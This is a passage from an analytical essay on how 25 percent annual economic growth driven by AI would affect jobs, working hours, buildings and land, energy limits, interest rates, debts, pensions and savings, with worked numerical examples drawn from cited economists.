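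Trammell doubts that they will, because inventors keep coming up with new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Singers still get almost none of that money, because people found cars and smartphones to buy instead. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because other firms invented new sodas. The company could not have prevented this by keeping its own product scarce.

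Human services also take up the customer's time. A passenger who prefers a driverless car would not choose a human driver even if the ride were free, and someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up whatever entertainment machines could provide instead. Trammell's statistical evidence comes from a study by Joachim Hubmer, which Imas also cites. At any given time, richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labor to make, but the labor share fell as the whole country grew richer because technology created more uses for capital.

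In answer, Imas claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if the overall labor share falls. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and billionaires, who can buy anything, spend a lot on handmade clothes and food. A comment under the essay, evidently by Trammell, objects that today's billionaires can choose only among today's products. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to what an American with an income of $40,000 buys now. The two economists have since discussed the question in a joint interview, *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026).

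Trammell's evidence seems the better guide to thirty years of 25 percent growth, which would presumably bring many new products, though Imas's may be better for the first few years. The growth rate also limits how far Imas can be right, because the economy can keep growing by 25 percent only while people spend little on human services, at most 17 percent of their money in the earlier example.

The workers themselves could live well on even a small share of such an economy. If 5 percent of income went to human services after thirty years, and all of that money went to the same number of workers as today, average pay would be 67 times today's. But a few performers could collect most of it. Forethought notes that top entertainers alone might keep the labor share above zero while everyone else's pay shrank as a fraction of GDP.

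### Training, careers and working hours

If the economy grew by 25 percent a year, it would reach 2.4 times its starting size in the four years a student takes to finish a degree. At today's growth rate, a similar increase, about 2.7-fold, takes a forty-year career. Over a career of that length at 25 percent growth, the economy would become about 7,500 times as large.

Choosing what to study would be much riskier. Suppose a degree takes four years and raises pay by half, and the interest rate equals the growth rate of pay. Ignoring tuition, the graduate needs eight years of work to make up for the four years without earnings. Twelve years after enrollment, the economy is about 15 times as large, and the degree has paid off only if machines still haven't mastered the subject. Short courses taken repeatedly and skills useful in many jobs would be safer.

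Ordinary employment practices would also work less well. If average pay rose 25 percent a year along with the economy, a worker on a three-year contract with annual raises of 3 percent would end up earning 56 percent of what they would have earned with average raises. Losing a job would set workers back further than it does now. In the survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to take about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search. At 25 percent annual growth, the economy would grow by 16 percent in eight months.

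The economist Tyler Cowen still expects plenty of jobs. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that many people will collect and organize data for AI systems, take part in medical and other experiments, or travel abroad to help other countries adopt AI. Cowen expects "AI maniacs" to do well, such as a 15-year-old with terrible grades who runs a company that makes AI agents. Cowen is less hopeful about people who went to the right schools and followed the rules into law, finance or consulting, and guesses that two thirds of them are "toast" over 20 to 25 years. At 25 percent annual growth, the economy would be between 87 and 265 times as large by then, so Cowen seems to have a much slower change in mind.

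Higher pay has two opposite effects on how much people want to work. It lets them afford more free time, but it also makes each free hour cost more in lost earnings. John Maynard Keynes expected the first effect to be stronger, and his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* predicted a fifteen-hour working week. If pay kept up with growth of 25 percent a year, someone who works 40 hours a week today could earn the same income in 15 hours after four and a half years. After ten years it would take a little over four hours, and after thirty, three minutes.

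But few people work fifteen hours a week now, although they could match 1930 living standards with much less work. Cowen estimates that even Germans, who have some of the shortest hours, work 30 to 32 hours a week. People have instead taken much of their extra leisure in retirement, by retiring earlier and living longer in good health.

Rising pay has so far let people afford more free time, but it has also increased the pay they lose by taking time off. Automation could separate these two effects. If pay levels off at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, as Restrepo expects, while people's other income keeps rising, they can afford more free time without losing more pay for each hour off. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the best policy would then be to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Most welfare systems instead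 push people with low earnings to take jobs. Anyone who liked the structure or company of work could carry on regardless of pay, and some would have what Korinek and Juelfs call "nostalgic jobs", where employers want a human even though a machine would be cheaper and better.

Cowen predicts that people will work harder before any of this leisure arrives, because they will have to rebuild most institutions around AI and those who learn to use it early will have a lead. In his view, an 18-year-old who waits until 23 to learn it will be years behind. He was 64 when he gave the talk, and he says he works much harder because of AI and does not expect to see the "leisure dividend" without a much longer life. His evidence is mostly personal, and his audience at an AI company was hardly typical of the workforce.

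At 25 percent growth, whether people should work more now or later depends on how their pay will change. If machines will take over a profession within a few years, it makes sense for its members to work as much as they can now and rest later. If pay instead kept up with growth, an hour of work that earns $30 today would earn about $280 in ten years. Unless savings grew as fast, it would then be better to rest first and work later.

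## How would homes, cities and possessions change?

If builders kept pace with an economy growing 25 percent a year, most buildings would be less than five years old. Whether they could keep pace would depend on robots, building rules and what people wanted more of, and later also on energy.

### How old would buildings be?

Suppose the stock of buildings grows at a rate *g*, and that buildings wear out or come down at a rate *d*, whatever their age. *A* years ago the stock was e^(−*gA*) times its present size, and a fraction e^(−*dA*) of it still stands. The share of today's stock that is more than *A* years old is therefore

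e^(−(*g* + *d*)*A*),

and the average age is 1/(*g* + *d*). Both rates compound continuously, so growth of 25 percent a year enters the formula as 22.3 percent. The table uses 2 percent for *d*, the low end of the 2 to 4 percent of their value that structures lose each year, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

| Growth of the building stock per year | Average age | Share under five years old | Size after ten years |
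|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 22 years | 20% | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 15 years | 29% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 9 years | 44% | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 4 years | 70% | 9.3 times |

These figures apply after a long period of growth, but a country would get close to them quickly. After ten years of 25 percent growth, nine buildings in ten would be less than ten years old. After thirty years, more than half of today's buildings would still be standing, but they would make up only about one in 1,500 buildings.

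Some places could differ greatly from the average. If a city banned new construction, its buildings would keep aging however fast other cities grew, and its residents might notice the boom mainly when they traveled.

The bottom row assumes that the stock of buildings grows as fast as GDP, which would be difficult. At 2.5 percent growth, builders add about 4.5 percent to the stock each year, including replacements. At 25 percent they would have to add 24 percent, so construction would have to jump more than fivefold and then keep growing. After ten years, builders would be constructing 50 times as much each year as they do now. If they built less, the middle rows would be a better guide, and space would become scarce relative to people's incomes. The number of homes in most rich countries has already grown more slowly than GDP, which is largely why the average home there is older than 22 years.

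### Could builders keep up?

Construction's record gives little reason to expect rapid productivity growth. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that output per American construction worker fell by more than 30 percent between 1970 and 2020, while productivity in the whole economy doubled. Potter (2025) cites estimates by the consulting firm McKinsey that productivity rose 1.1-fold in construction, 8.6-fold in manufacturing and 16-fold in agriculture between 1947 and 2010. If construction productivity stayed flat, 50 times as much building would take 50 times as many builders. In a country where one worker in twenty is a builder, that would be two and a half times the whole workforce.

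Some of the decline may be measurement error. NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), from the home builders' trade association, points out that the official price index for new homes accounts for size, bathrooms and type of heating, but not for better materials or more efficient systems. But Yeh notes that the number of homes built per worker has stagnated too, and the Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing work by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, concludes that the problem is real. No plausible correction would turn the decline into growth of 25 percent a year.

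Robots would remove the shortage of builders and, if they work, would quickly pay for themselves. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calculates that a humanoid robot working almost around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. If it cost $30,000 to make, it would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) assumes a price of $100,000 and still finds a payback time of less than six months. Both calculations assume a robot as capable as the worker it replaces, and a building site is one of the harder places to achieve that.

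But a shortage of workers may not be what has held construction back. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* connects the decline in productivity with stricter land-use rules, which keep projects and firms small. It estimates that American home builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers', assuming half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) found that builders get less out of their materials than they used to, and that states with more productive builders don't win a larger share of the work. Robots alone would not fix these problems, and even the 60 percent gain would equal only about two years of growth at 25 percent.

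The economy would also grow considerably during construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days by one count and ten months by another, but most factories take one to two years. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* guesses that robots could finish large structures in three to six months. At 25 percent annual growth, the economy would grow by 56 percent over two years of construction and by 12 percent over six months. If a subway line took ten years to plan and build, the city's output would reach about nine times its original level by the time the line opened. Planners would do better to choose projects they could extend piece by piece, such as bus routes.

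Faster construction doesn't help if permits take just as long. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, accepts that legal limits have pushed home prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he expects some governments to allow almost unlimited building, as Dubai and parts of China have done, because it would bring in so much income. Others would then relax their rules for fear of falling behind. AI could also take over much of the paperwork.

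This argument is much stronger for factories than for homes. A robot factory in the desert can sell to the whole world, but an apartment for someone living in San Francisco has to be in San Francisco. Housing could even become scarcer in the early years of a boom if investors in power plants and data centers outbid home builders for workers and machinery.

People also might not want nine times the floor space. Shulman notes that people spend heavily on housing as they get richer. In Shenzhen, living space per person grew about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in output per head. At that ratio, a 100-square-meter home would grow to about 240 square meters after ten years and nearly 1,500 after thirty. But Shenzhen's residents started with about 8 square meters each, so they probably wanted more space much more urgently than people who already have a spare room. *The Limits to (Explosive)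 Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, warns that owners who keep reinvesting without regard to what people consume end up with ghost cities.

People might prefer better homes to bigger ones. They might want more light, thicker walls, a workshop or a pool. Even then, buildings could be quite new. If floor space doubled in ten years and owners replaced a tenth of it every year, the average building would be about six years old.

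### Would urban land become more valuable?

Cheap construction makes land a larger part of the price of a home. Take a home that costs $300,000 to build on land worth $100,000. If robots cut the building cost by 80 percent and the land becomes nine times as valuable, the home costs $960,000, and 94 percent of that is land. The price has risen 2.4 times, so the home is much easier to buy for someone whose income has also risen ninefold, but slightly harder for someone whose income has only doubled.

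Land itself is plentiful. Australia has about three people per square kilometer, compared with about 8,000 in Singapore. But people pay for location, meaning the jobs, shops, schools and friends within reach, and the price depends on how many others want the same spot and what else they could do with it.

Central land could rise in value because its supply is fixed. If people kept spending the same share of their income on good locations, rents there would grow as fast as the economy. For the same reason, Shulman expects machines and other goods that people can make more of to lose value compared with natural resources.

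Power plants and factories would also compete for land. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* that solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. People now use 18 terawatts, which would take 0.3 percent of the land. If energy use grew by 25 percent a year, the panels would need about 3 percent of the land after 10 years, 26 percent after 20 years and all of it after 26 years. For the first decade or so the panels could go in deserts, so they would hardly affect the price of an apartment. After that they would compete with farms, and people would have to put panels at sea or find other sources of power.

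Property values could fall if driverless cars let people live farther from city centers. People who could sleep or work on the way might accept an hour's journey instead of half an hour. They could then live twice as far out, which would quadruple the area within reach. Many people also live in expensive cities because the well-paid jobs are there. If machines did most of the work and people lived on other income, they could move somewhere cheaper. Robots could also make tall buildings cheaper, so more homes could be built on each site where the rules allow it.

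This side has some historical support. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a recent study that attributes much of Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution to the economy becoming less dependent on land, as people found ways to produce more without needing more fields.

But land can become less important to the economy without becoming cheaper. For total rents to stay flat during ten years of 25 percent growth, land's share of national income must fall by 89 percent, and for rents to drop, it must fall even further. Such a decline seems too fast to expect across the whole country, even with excellent driverless cars. Rents in individual districts could still change sharply, collapsing near offices that nobody needs and soaring by the sea, especially for sought-after addresses. Sale prices are harder to predict than rents because they also depend on interest rates.

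### Would possessions age like computers?

Computers are the best example of a possession that improved this quickly for decades. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The industrial explosion* that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows 41 percent a year. At that rate, a four-year-old computer has a quarter of the performance the same money would buy today, even if it works as well as when it was new.

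Owners responded by replacing machines that still worked. *Capital vs. Concrete* (2026), a blog post on data centers, puts the life of the computers at 3 to 5 years and that of the building at 15 to 25, so one building houses about five generations of machines. Households also replaced their computers every few years, passed the old ones to children or left them in a drawer, and rarely paid extra for a computer that would last twenty years.

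Fast growth would encourage people to buy less durable goods and replace them more often. Suppose a chair that lasts five years costs $100 and one that lasts twenty costs $250. If prices and incomes never change, the durable chair is better value, because four cheap ones cost $400 over the same twenty years. But if incomes grow by 25 percent a year and chair prices stay the same, each replacement takes up about a third as much of a person's income as the chair before it. Measured against today's income, the four cheap chairs then cost $147, less than the durable one.

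Firms would face a similar choice. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* explains that today's low interest rates favor equipment that lasts for decades, and that fast growth would favor shorter-lived equipment instead. In part 4 of the series, Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of the usual twenty-five, because thinner panels take much less material and energy to make.

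Repairs would become less common if people still had to do them. In the earlier example, the price of human services rose by 29 percent a year relative to manufactured goods. At that rate, a repair that costs half as much as a new washing machine today would cost more than the machine itself within three years. Robots that could do repairs would change this and also help with the large amount of discarded furniture and appliances.

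Not all possessions would become obsolete the way computers do. An old computer often becomes useless because new software won't run on it, but a newer chair doesn't make a ten-year-old one less comfortable. People also grow attached to some of their things, such as a grandmother's table, and wouldn't see a newer model as a replacement. Most importantly, the economy could grow 25 percent a year without every product getting 25 percent better, because some of the growth could come from making more of the same things. People soon run out of time to use them. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can drive. It regards his collection as closer to savings than to consumption.

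### How fast could industry expand?

Shulman thinks physical output could grow much faster than 25 percent a year. In his account, AI first designs better robots and directs the people who build them. Robots then replace those people, and the speed of growth depends on how long it takes to use existing factories, mines, power plants and chip plants to build an equal number of new ones. He thinks this doubling could eventually take a few months, and that such a transition is more likely than not to begin within twenty years.

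Biology shows that the laws of physics permit very fast copying, since cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms take longer, and that an economy is more complicated than duckweed. Shulman agreed about the trend, but attributed much of it to how hard large animals must work for their food. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks. He added that people spend years learning, whereas a trained AI can simply be copied. Copying AI answers the objection better for workers than for factories, which need thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order.

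MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with slower machines. Their automated factories could double in number every two years if all of them built more factories, but only three quarters do. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or 32 percent a year. This is just above the range considered here, and it requires no construction faster than people already manage. *The industrial explosion* adds an earlier stage, before robots take over, in which AI directs human workers so well that physical output rises tenfold within a few years. At 25 percent a year, a tenfold rise takes about ten years.

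All these calculations concern what would be possible if machines could do all the work. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's series shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely one is.

### When would energy run out?

If energy use grew as fast as output, at 25 percent a year, it would reach the planet's limits within a human lifetime. The timing depends on how much sunlight people could capture and on the estimate of current energy use.

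| Limit | Times today's energy use | Years at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land (Binder) | 333 | 26 |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth (Shulman) | 1,000 | 31 |
| 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth (Shulman) | 2,000 | 34 |
| All of it (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 10,000 | 41 |
| All of it (Shulman) | 20,000 | 44 |

The last two rows differ because Shulman rounds present energy use down to 10 terawatts. Doubling any of these limits adds only 3.1 years. Shulman thinks people could harvest roughly 5 to 10 percent, which would come to about a million watts each, compared with the 100 watts a human body runs on.

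Materials could run short sooner. A 100-terawatt system of Binder's design would need more iodine and cesium than the world's known reserves, and energy use would reach that level after about eight years. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without cesium. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar power for 100 times today's energy use could take 20 billion tons of copper, three times what geologists expect to find in usable deposits. They argue that better mining could extract copper from poorer rock and that engineers could use less copper. Such solutions have usually worked, but engineers have never had to find so many in so few years.

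Nuclear power would avoid the shortage of sunlight but would still heat the planet, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but reactors add new heat. If reactors supplied all the growth, their heat would equal about 1 percent of incoming sunlight after 21 years. By a simple radiation balance, this would directly warm the planet by almost 1 degree Celsius, rising to about 8 degrees ten years later. Shulman therefore expects heavy industry to move into space, where he estimates there is 2 billion times as much energy to use. At 25 percent annual growth, energy use would reach that limit in 96 years.

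If the whole economy used a tenth as much energy per dollar of output, it would reach each limit only ten years later. Steel and aluminum production has much less room to improve, because the best plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and Binder notes that decades of engineering have barely lowered that figure.

It would help much more if energy use kept growing more slowly than GDP. If energy use grew by 10 percent a year, it would take 97 years to reach 10,000 times today's level. Energy per dollar of output would then have to fall by 12 percent every year, which seems possible only if most of the growth came from software, medicine and better products rather than from more steel and concrete. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that physical growth and GDP growth can differ, though they worry mainly about the opposite case, in which factories multiply but GDP does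 not reflect it. If the building stock also grew by 10 percent a year, the average building would be nine years old instead of four.

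## What would happen to savings, debts and pensions?

Growth of 25 percent a year would probably push real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to 26 percent or more, if most people shared in the growth. The real rate on ten-year US government bonds was 2.9 percent in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). A rise to 26 percent would wipe out most of the value of old bonds and make new loans very expensive. The examples below assume stable prices, so real and ordinary interest rates are the same.

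### Why fast growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them by then. Many would rather borrow, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Suppose a person consumes *C* this year and (1 + *g*)*C* next year. Economists often assume that one more dollar is worth *C*^(−θ) to someone who consumes *C*. The number θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. People are also impatient, and discount next year's satisfaction at a rate ρ. Someone who saves a dollar gives up *C*^(−θ) now and gets 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the real interest rate. They have no reason to save more or less when the two are worth the same:

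*C*^(−θ) = (1 + *r*) × ((1 + *g*)*C*)^(−θ) / (1 + ρ).

Solving for the interest rate gives 1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^θ. At ordinary growth rates this is very close to

*r* = ρ + θ*g*,

or impatience plus the dislike of uneven consumption times the growth in consumption. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. The table sets impatience at 1 percent.

| θ | Real rate at 2.5% growth | Real rate at 25% growth | Same, without the approximation |
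|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 13.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 6% | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 126% | 208% |

The rows cover the range economists usually consider, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Macroeconomists often put θ above 1, while asset-pricing researchers typically put it below 1, partly because they infer it from different behavior. One study of how borrowers respond to jumps in mortgage rates implies a θ of 10. Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with real interest rates in dozens of countries, and their estimates average about 0.5. A value of 10 can hardly be right for the whole economy, since it would put the real rate at 21 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent. But none of these studies covered people who expected to be nine times as rich in ten years, so any value for the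 central case is an extrapolation.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate, because people save in case things go badly. In the standard formula, it subtracts θ²/2 times the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and growth typically misses its average by 20 percentage points, the rate falls by 8 points, from 51 to 43 percent. New products could have a larger effect. If they keep giving people better things to buy, as Trammell expects, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich people become. People would have no reason to save less, and fast growth might not raise interest rates at all.

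The largest doubt is about who gets the growth. In the Ramsey rule, *g* is consumption growth among people who trade bonds, which can differ greatly from GDP growth. Someone who expects to lose their job to a machine and consume 5 percent less each year would save even at an interest rate of −4 percent if θ is 1. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most work. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Shares earn over 20 percentage points more than safe assets, up from 6 points before.

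An earlier model by Maresca (2025) had the opposite result, with households competing to own capital before AI arrives and pushing interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Chow and colleagues also reviewed several models in which households face individual risks, and found that faster growth still raised interest rates. So unequal growth doesn't guarantee low rates, but it makes a rate of 26 percent much less certain.

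### Old loans and new ones

Take a government bond that pays $4 a year for thirty years and then repays $100. If new bonds pay 26 percent, nobody will give $100 for it. Its price falls to the value of its remaining payments discounted at the new rate:

4 × (1 − 1.26^(−30)) / 0.26 + 100 × 1.26^(−30) ≈ $15.50.

At 51 percent the bond would be worth about $8. Shorter bonds would lose less. At 26 percent, a ten-year bond with the same interest payments would fall to $24 and a one-year bond to $83. Prices would also fall before the growth began if investors expected it. If they expected rates to stay at 4 percent for ten years and then jump to 26 percent, the thirty-year bond would drop to $43 immediately.

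People who kept their bonds would still receive every payment, but the payments would be small compared with other people's incomes. Someone who lent $100,000 for thirty years would get back less than the average person by then earned in a day.

Mortgage borrowers would gain what their lenders lost. A thirty-year, $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent costs about $21,800 a year, or 36 percent of a $60,000 income. If that income grew with the economy, the payments would take 12 percent of it after five years and 4 percent after ten. A household whose pay stayed flat would still spend 36 percent of its income on the mortgage.

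A new mortgage of the same size at 26 percent would cost $78,000 a year, more than the household earns. Paying $21,800 a year, the household could borrow only $84,000. People with old mortgages would be reluctant to move because they would have to give up their cheap loans.

Lenders could avoid this problem by letting payments rise with incomes. If payments grew by 25 percent a year, the first would be only $14,100. But that is far less than the first year's interest, so the debt would grow to more than $14 million before the borrower began to pay it down. That would still be less than a year's income for a household whose income had kept pace, but it would ruin one whose pay had leveled off because software could do the same work. Lenders might therefore offer such loans only to people who owned shares or other capital.

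Banks that had made many fixed-rate mortgages would be in serious trouble. A bank that earns 6 percent on its loans and has to pay depositors 26 percent loses $20 a year on every $100 it has lent. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after a much smaller rise in rates cut the value of its bonds.

### Would shares rise or fall?

Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. If dividends grow at a constant rate *g* forever, a share is worth

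*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*),

where *D* is next year's dividend. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption and, for simplicity, investors demand no extra return for risk. By the Ramsey rule, *r* − *g* equals ρ + (θ − 1)*g*. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel, and shares cost 100 times their dividends at any growth rate. If θ is 2, they cost 29 times their dividends when growth is 2.5 percent and less than 4 times when it is 25 percent, a fall of 87 percent. If θ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues states this condition the wrong way round, although its example is correct.)

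A crash of this kind would hurt people who had to sell and help those who were still buying. In the example with θ at 2, dividends grow so fast that the share price recovers in nine years, and someone who reinvests them recovers their losses in five. Workers in their thirties could wait that long, but many retired people would have to sell sooner.

Not every company would share in the growth. Chow and colleagues point out that private companies might develop the most valuable AI, that some AI companies have promised to limit their profits, and that a government might take over a company that became too powerful. Even if total dividends grew by 25 percent a year, much of the increase could go to shareholders in new firms, or to investors who bought new shares that existing companies issued to pay for machines.

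### Could governments afford their debts?

A government that owed 100 percent of GDP would benefit from fast growth if its debt had a fixed rate and a long time to run. After ten years of 25 percent growth, the same debt would equal 11 percent of GDP. But governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, and would have to pay the new interest rate on those.

| When the debt comes due | Debt, share of GDP | Yearly interest at 26%, share of GDP |
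|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 26% |
| After 5 years | 33% | 8.5% |
| After 10 years | 11% | 2.8% |

If the government then borrowed to pay the interest too, its debt would grow by 26 percent a year and hardly change as a share of GDP. At an interest rate of 51 percent, debt as a share of GDP would double every 3.7 years. So growth doesn't automatically solve a debt problem, and the outcome depends heavily on how much of the debt comes due in the first few years.

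The US Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 100 percent of GDP today to 172 percent by 2055. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig use the office's estimates to calculate that debt would reach only about 124 percent if growth were half a percentage point faster. Faster growth helps because tax revenue rises with incomes, while spending on the health programs Medicare and Medicaid depends more on how many people are old or poor. In the office's estimates, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of revenue lost to slower growth.

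This estimate cannot simply be scaled up to 25 percent growth. Medicare pays for nurses, whose wages would rise ninefold in ten years if they kept up with the economy. If wages lagged, more income would go to owners of capital, whom most governments tax more lightly than workers. Kung and Paron also warn that politicians might give the windfall away, as Congress did with the surpluses of the late 1990s when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003.

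### What would happen to pensions?

A pension that rises only with prices would fall from 40 percent of average income to 4.3 percent after ten years of 25 percent growth, and to 0.5 percent after twenty. The pensioner could still buy the same basket of goods, but less of other people's time. In the earlier example with 2 percent inflation, the pension would buy only an eighth as many haircuts, or hours of help at home from a human carer, after ten years.

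A pension linked to wages would stay at 40 percent of average income if labor's share of income held steady. If that share fell from 60 to 6 percent in ten years, the pension would drop to 4 percent of average income, slightly less than one linked to prices.

American Social Security bases a person's first pension on past wages and then raises it with prices, as Kung and Paron explain. If wages grew by 25 percent a year, someone who retired ten years after a neighbor with a similar career could start with a pension about nine times as large as the neighbor's, a gap few voters would accept for long.

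Governments could easily afford to raise price-linked pensions in line with average income. If these pensions cost 5 percent of GDP today and the number of pensioners stayed the same, they would cost about 0.5 percent in ten years without the increase and 5 percent with it. The money might have to come from a different tax, however, because many pension systems rely on contributions from wages.

Income from a private pension would depend heavily on the date of retirement. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $100,000 can buy a fixed income of about $7,400 a year for twenty years, and at 26 percent it can buy about $26,300 a year. Someone who bought such an income just before rates rose would keep receiving the lower amount, while a neighbor who had kept the money in a bank account could buy the higher one.

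### Do bond markets expect such growth?

If investors expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. Anyone who foresaw the growth before others did could borrow cheaply for thirty years or bet on a fall in bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post in early 2023, when US real interest rates were about 1.6 percent. They concluded that either AI capable of causing such growth was unlikely to arrive for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Fear of human extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

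Their statistical evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Real interest rates rose on average by about half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, but changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

The test is also better at detecting whether investors are confident of such growth than whether they give it a modest chance. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that real rates will be 26 percent for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. Averaging the value of a dollar paid in ten years over the two cases gives a yield of only 2.9 percent. If they thought the two cases were equally likely, the yield would be about 8 percent. So today's rates are good evidence that investors don't consider such growth likely within ten years, but they don't show that investors rule it out.

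Real interest rates rose considerably in 2026. In August they reached their highest level in more than a decade in the major economies, according to the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year US yields since February came from real rates rather than expected inflation. But AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies borrow so much to build data centers. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) lists this borrowing as one of several causes of the rise, along with growing government debt and doubts about the Federal Reserve.

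Two episodes last autumn give conflicting evidence about whether expectations for AI affect long-term yields. On October 15 the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite bad news about inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to worries about AI. In early November, AI shares fell sharply but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as a sign that government deficits had been driving yields up. A few days of trading are too little evidence to settle the question.

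*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) examines bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years.

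They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 of the releases, and most of the fall in yields happened around those. The fall around the other 13 was small and could easily have been chance.

Under the Ramsey rule, good news should have raised yields. If taken literally, with θ at 2, the results mean that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points, or most of rich countries' normal growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large. Investors may instead have come to see extinction, or an economy without scarcity, as less likely.

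Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about growth. Maresca proposes that the people who hold safe bonds expect to lose from AI. Another explanation is that AI enriches people who save most of what they gain, so more money goes into bonds. Kung and Paron suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

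Companies' spending suggests something different from what bond yields suggest. Wachter and Wachter, in a study cited by Andrews and Farboodi, argue that the amount large technology firms are investing in AI implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The bond market has clearly reacted to AI, but nobody has yet worked out what the reaction means.

### Why save at all?

Someone confident that their pay will grow with the economy has little need to save. With growth of 25 percent, a person who earns $60,000 today would earn about $559,000 in ten years, so it makes little sense to live frugally now to have more then. At a real interest rate of 26 percent, saving would also do little to improve their position relative to others. A year's average income, saved for thirty years, would grow to 1.27 times the average income at that time. With growth of 2.5 percent and interest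 of 3.5 percent, it would grow to 1.34 times.

But the same savings would be very valuable to someone who lost their pay. At 26 percent, $60,000 would grow in less than six years into enough to pay out $60,000 a year without shrinking. Starting with $5,000, reaching that amount would take about 17 years. Small savings could replace a wage if ordinary savers could earn that return and had something to live on in the meantime. If Maresca's later model is right, a bank account would pay almost nothing, and only people who held shares would benefit.

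Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that after full automation, early ownership of capital would decide who is rich for generations. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital earned less and workers earned more whenever there were too few people to use the machines. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

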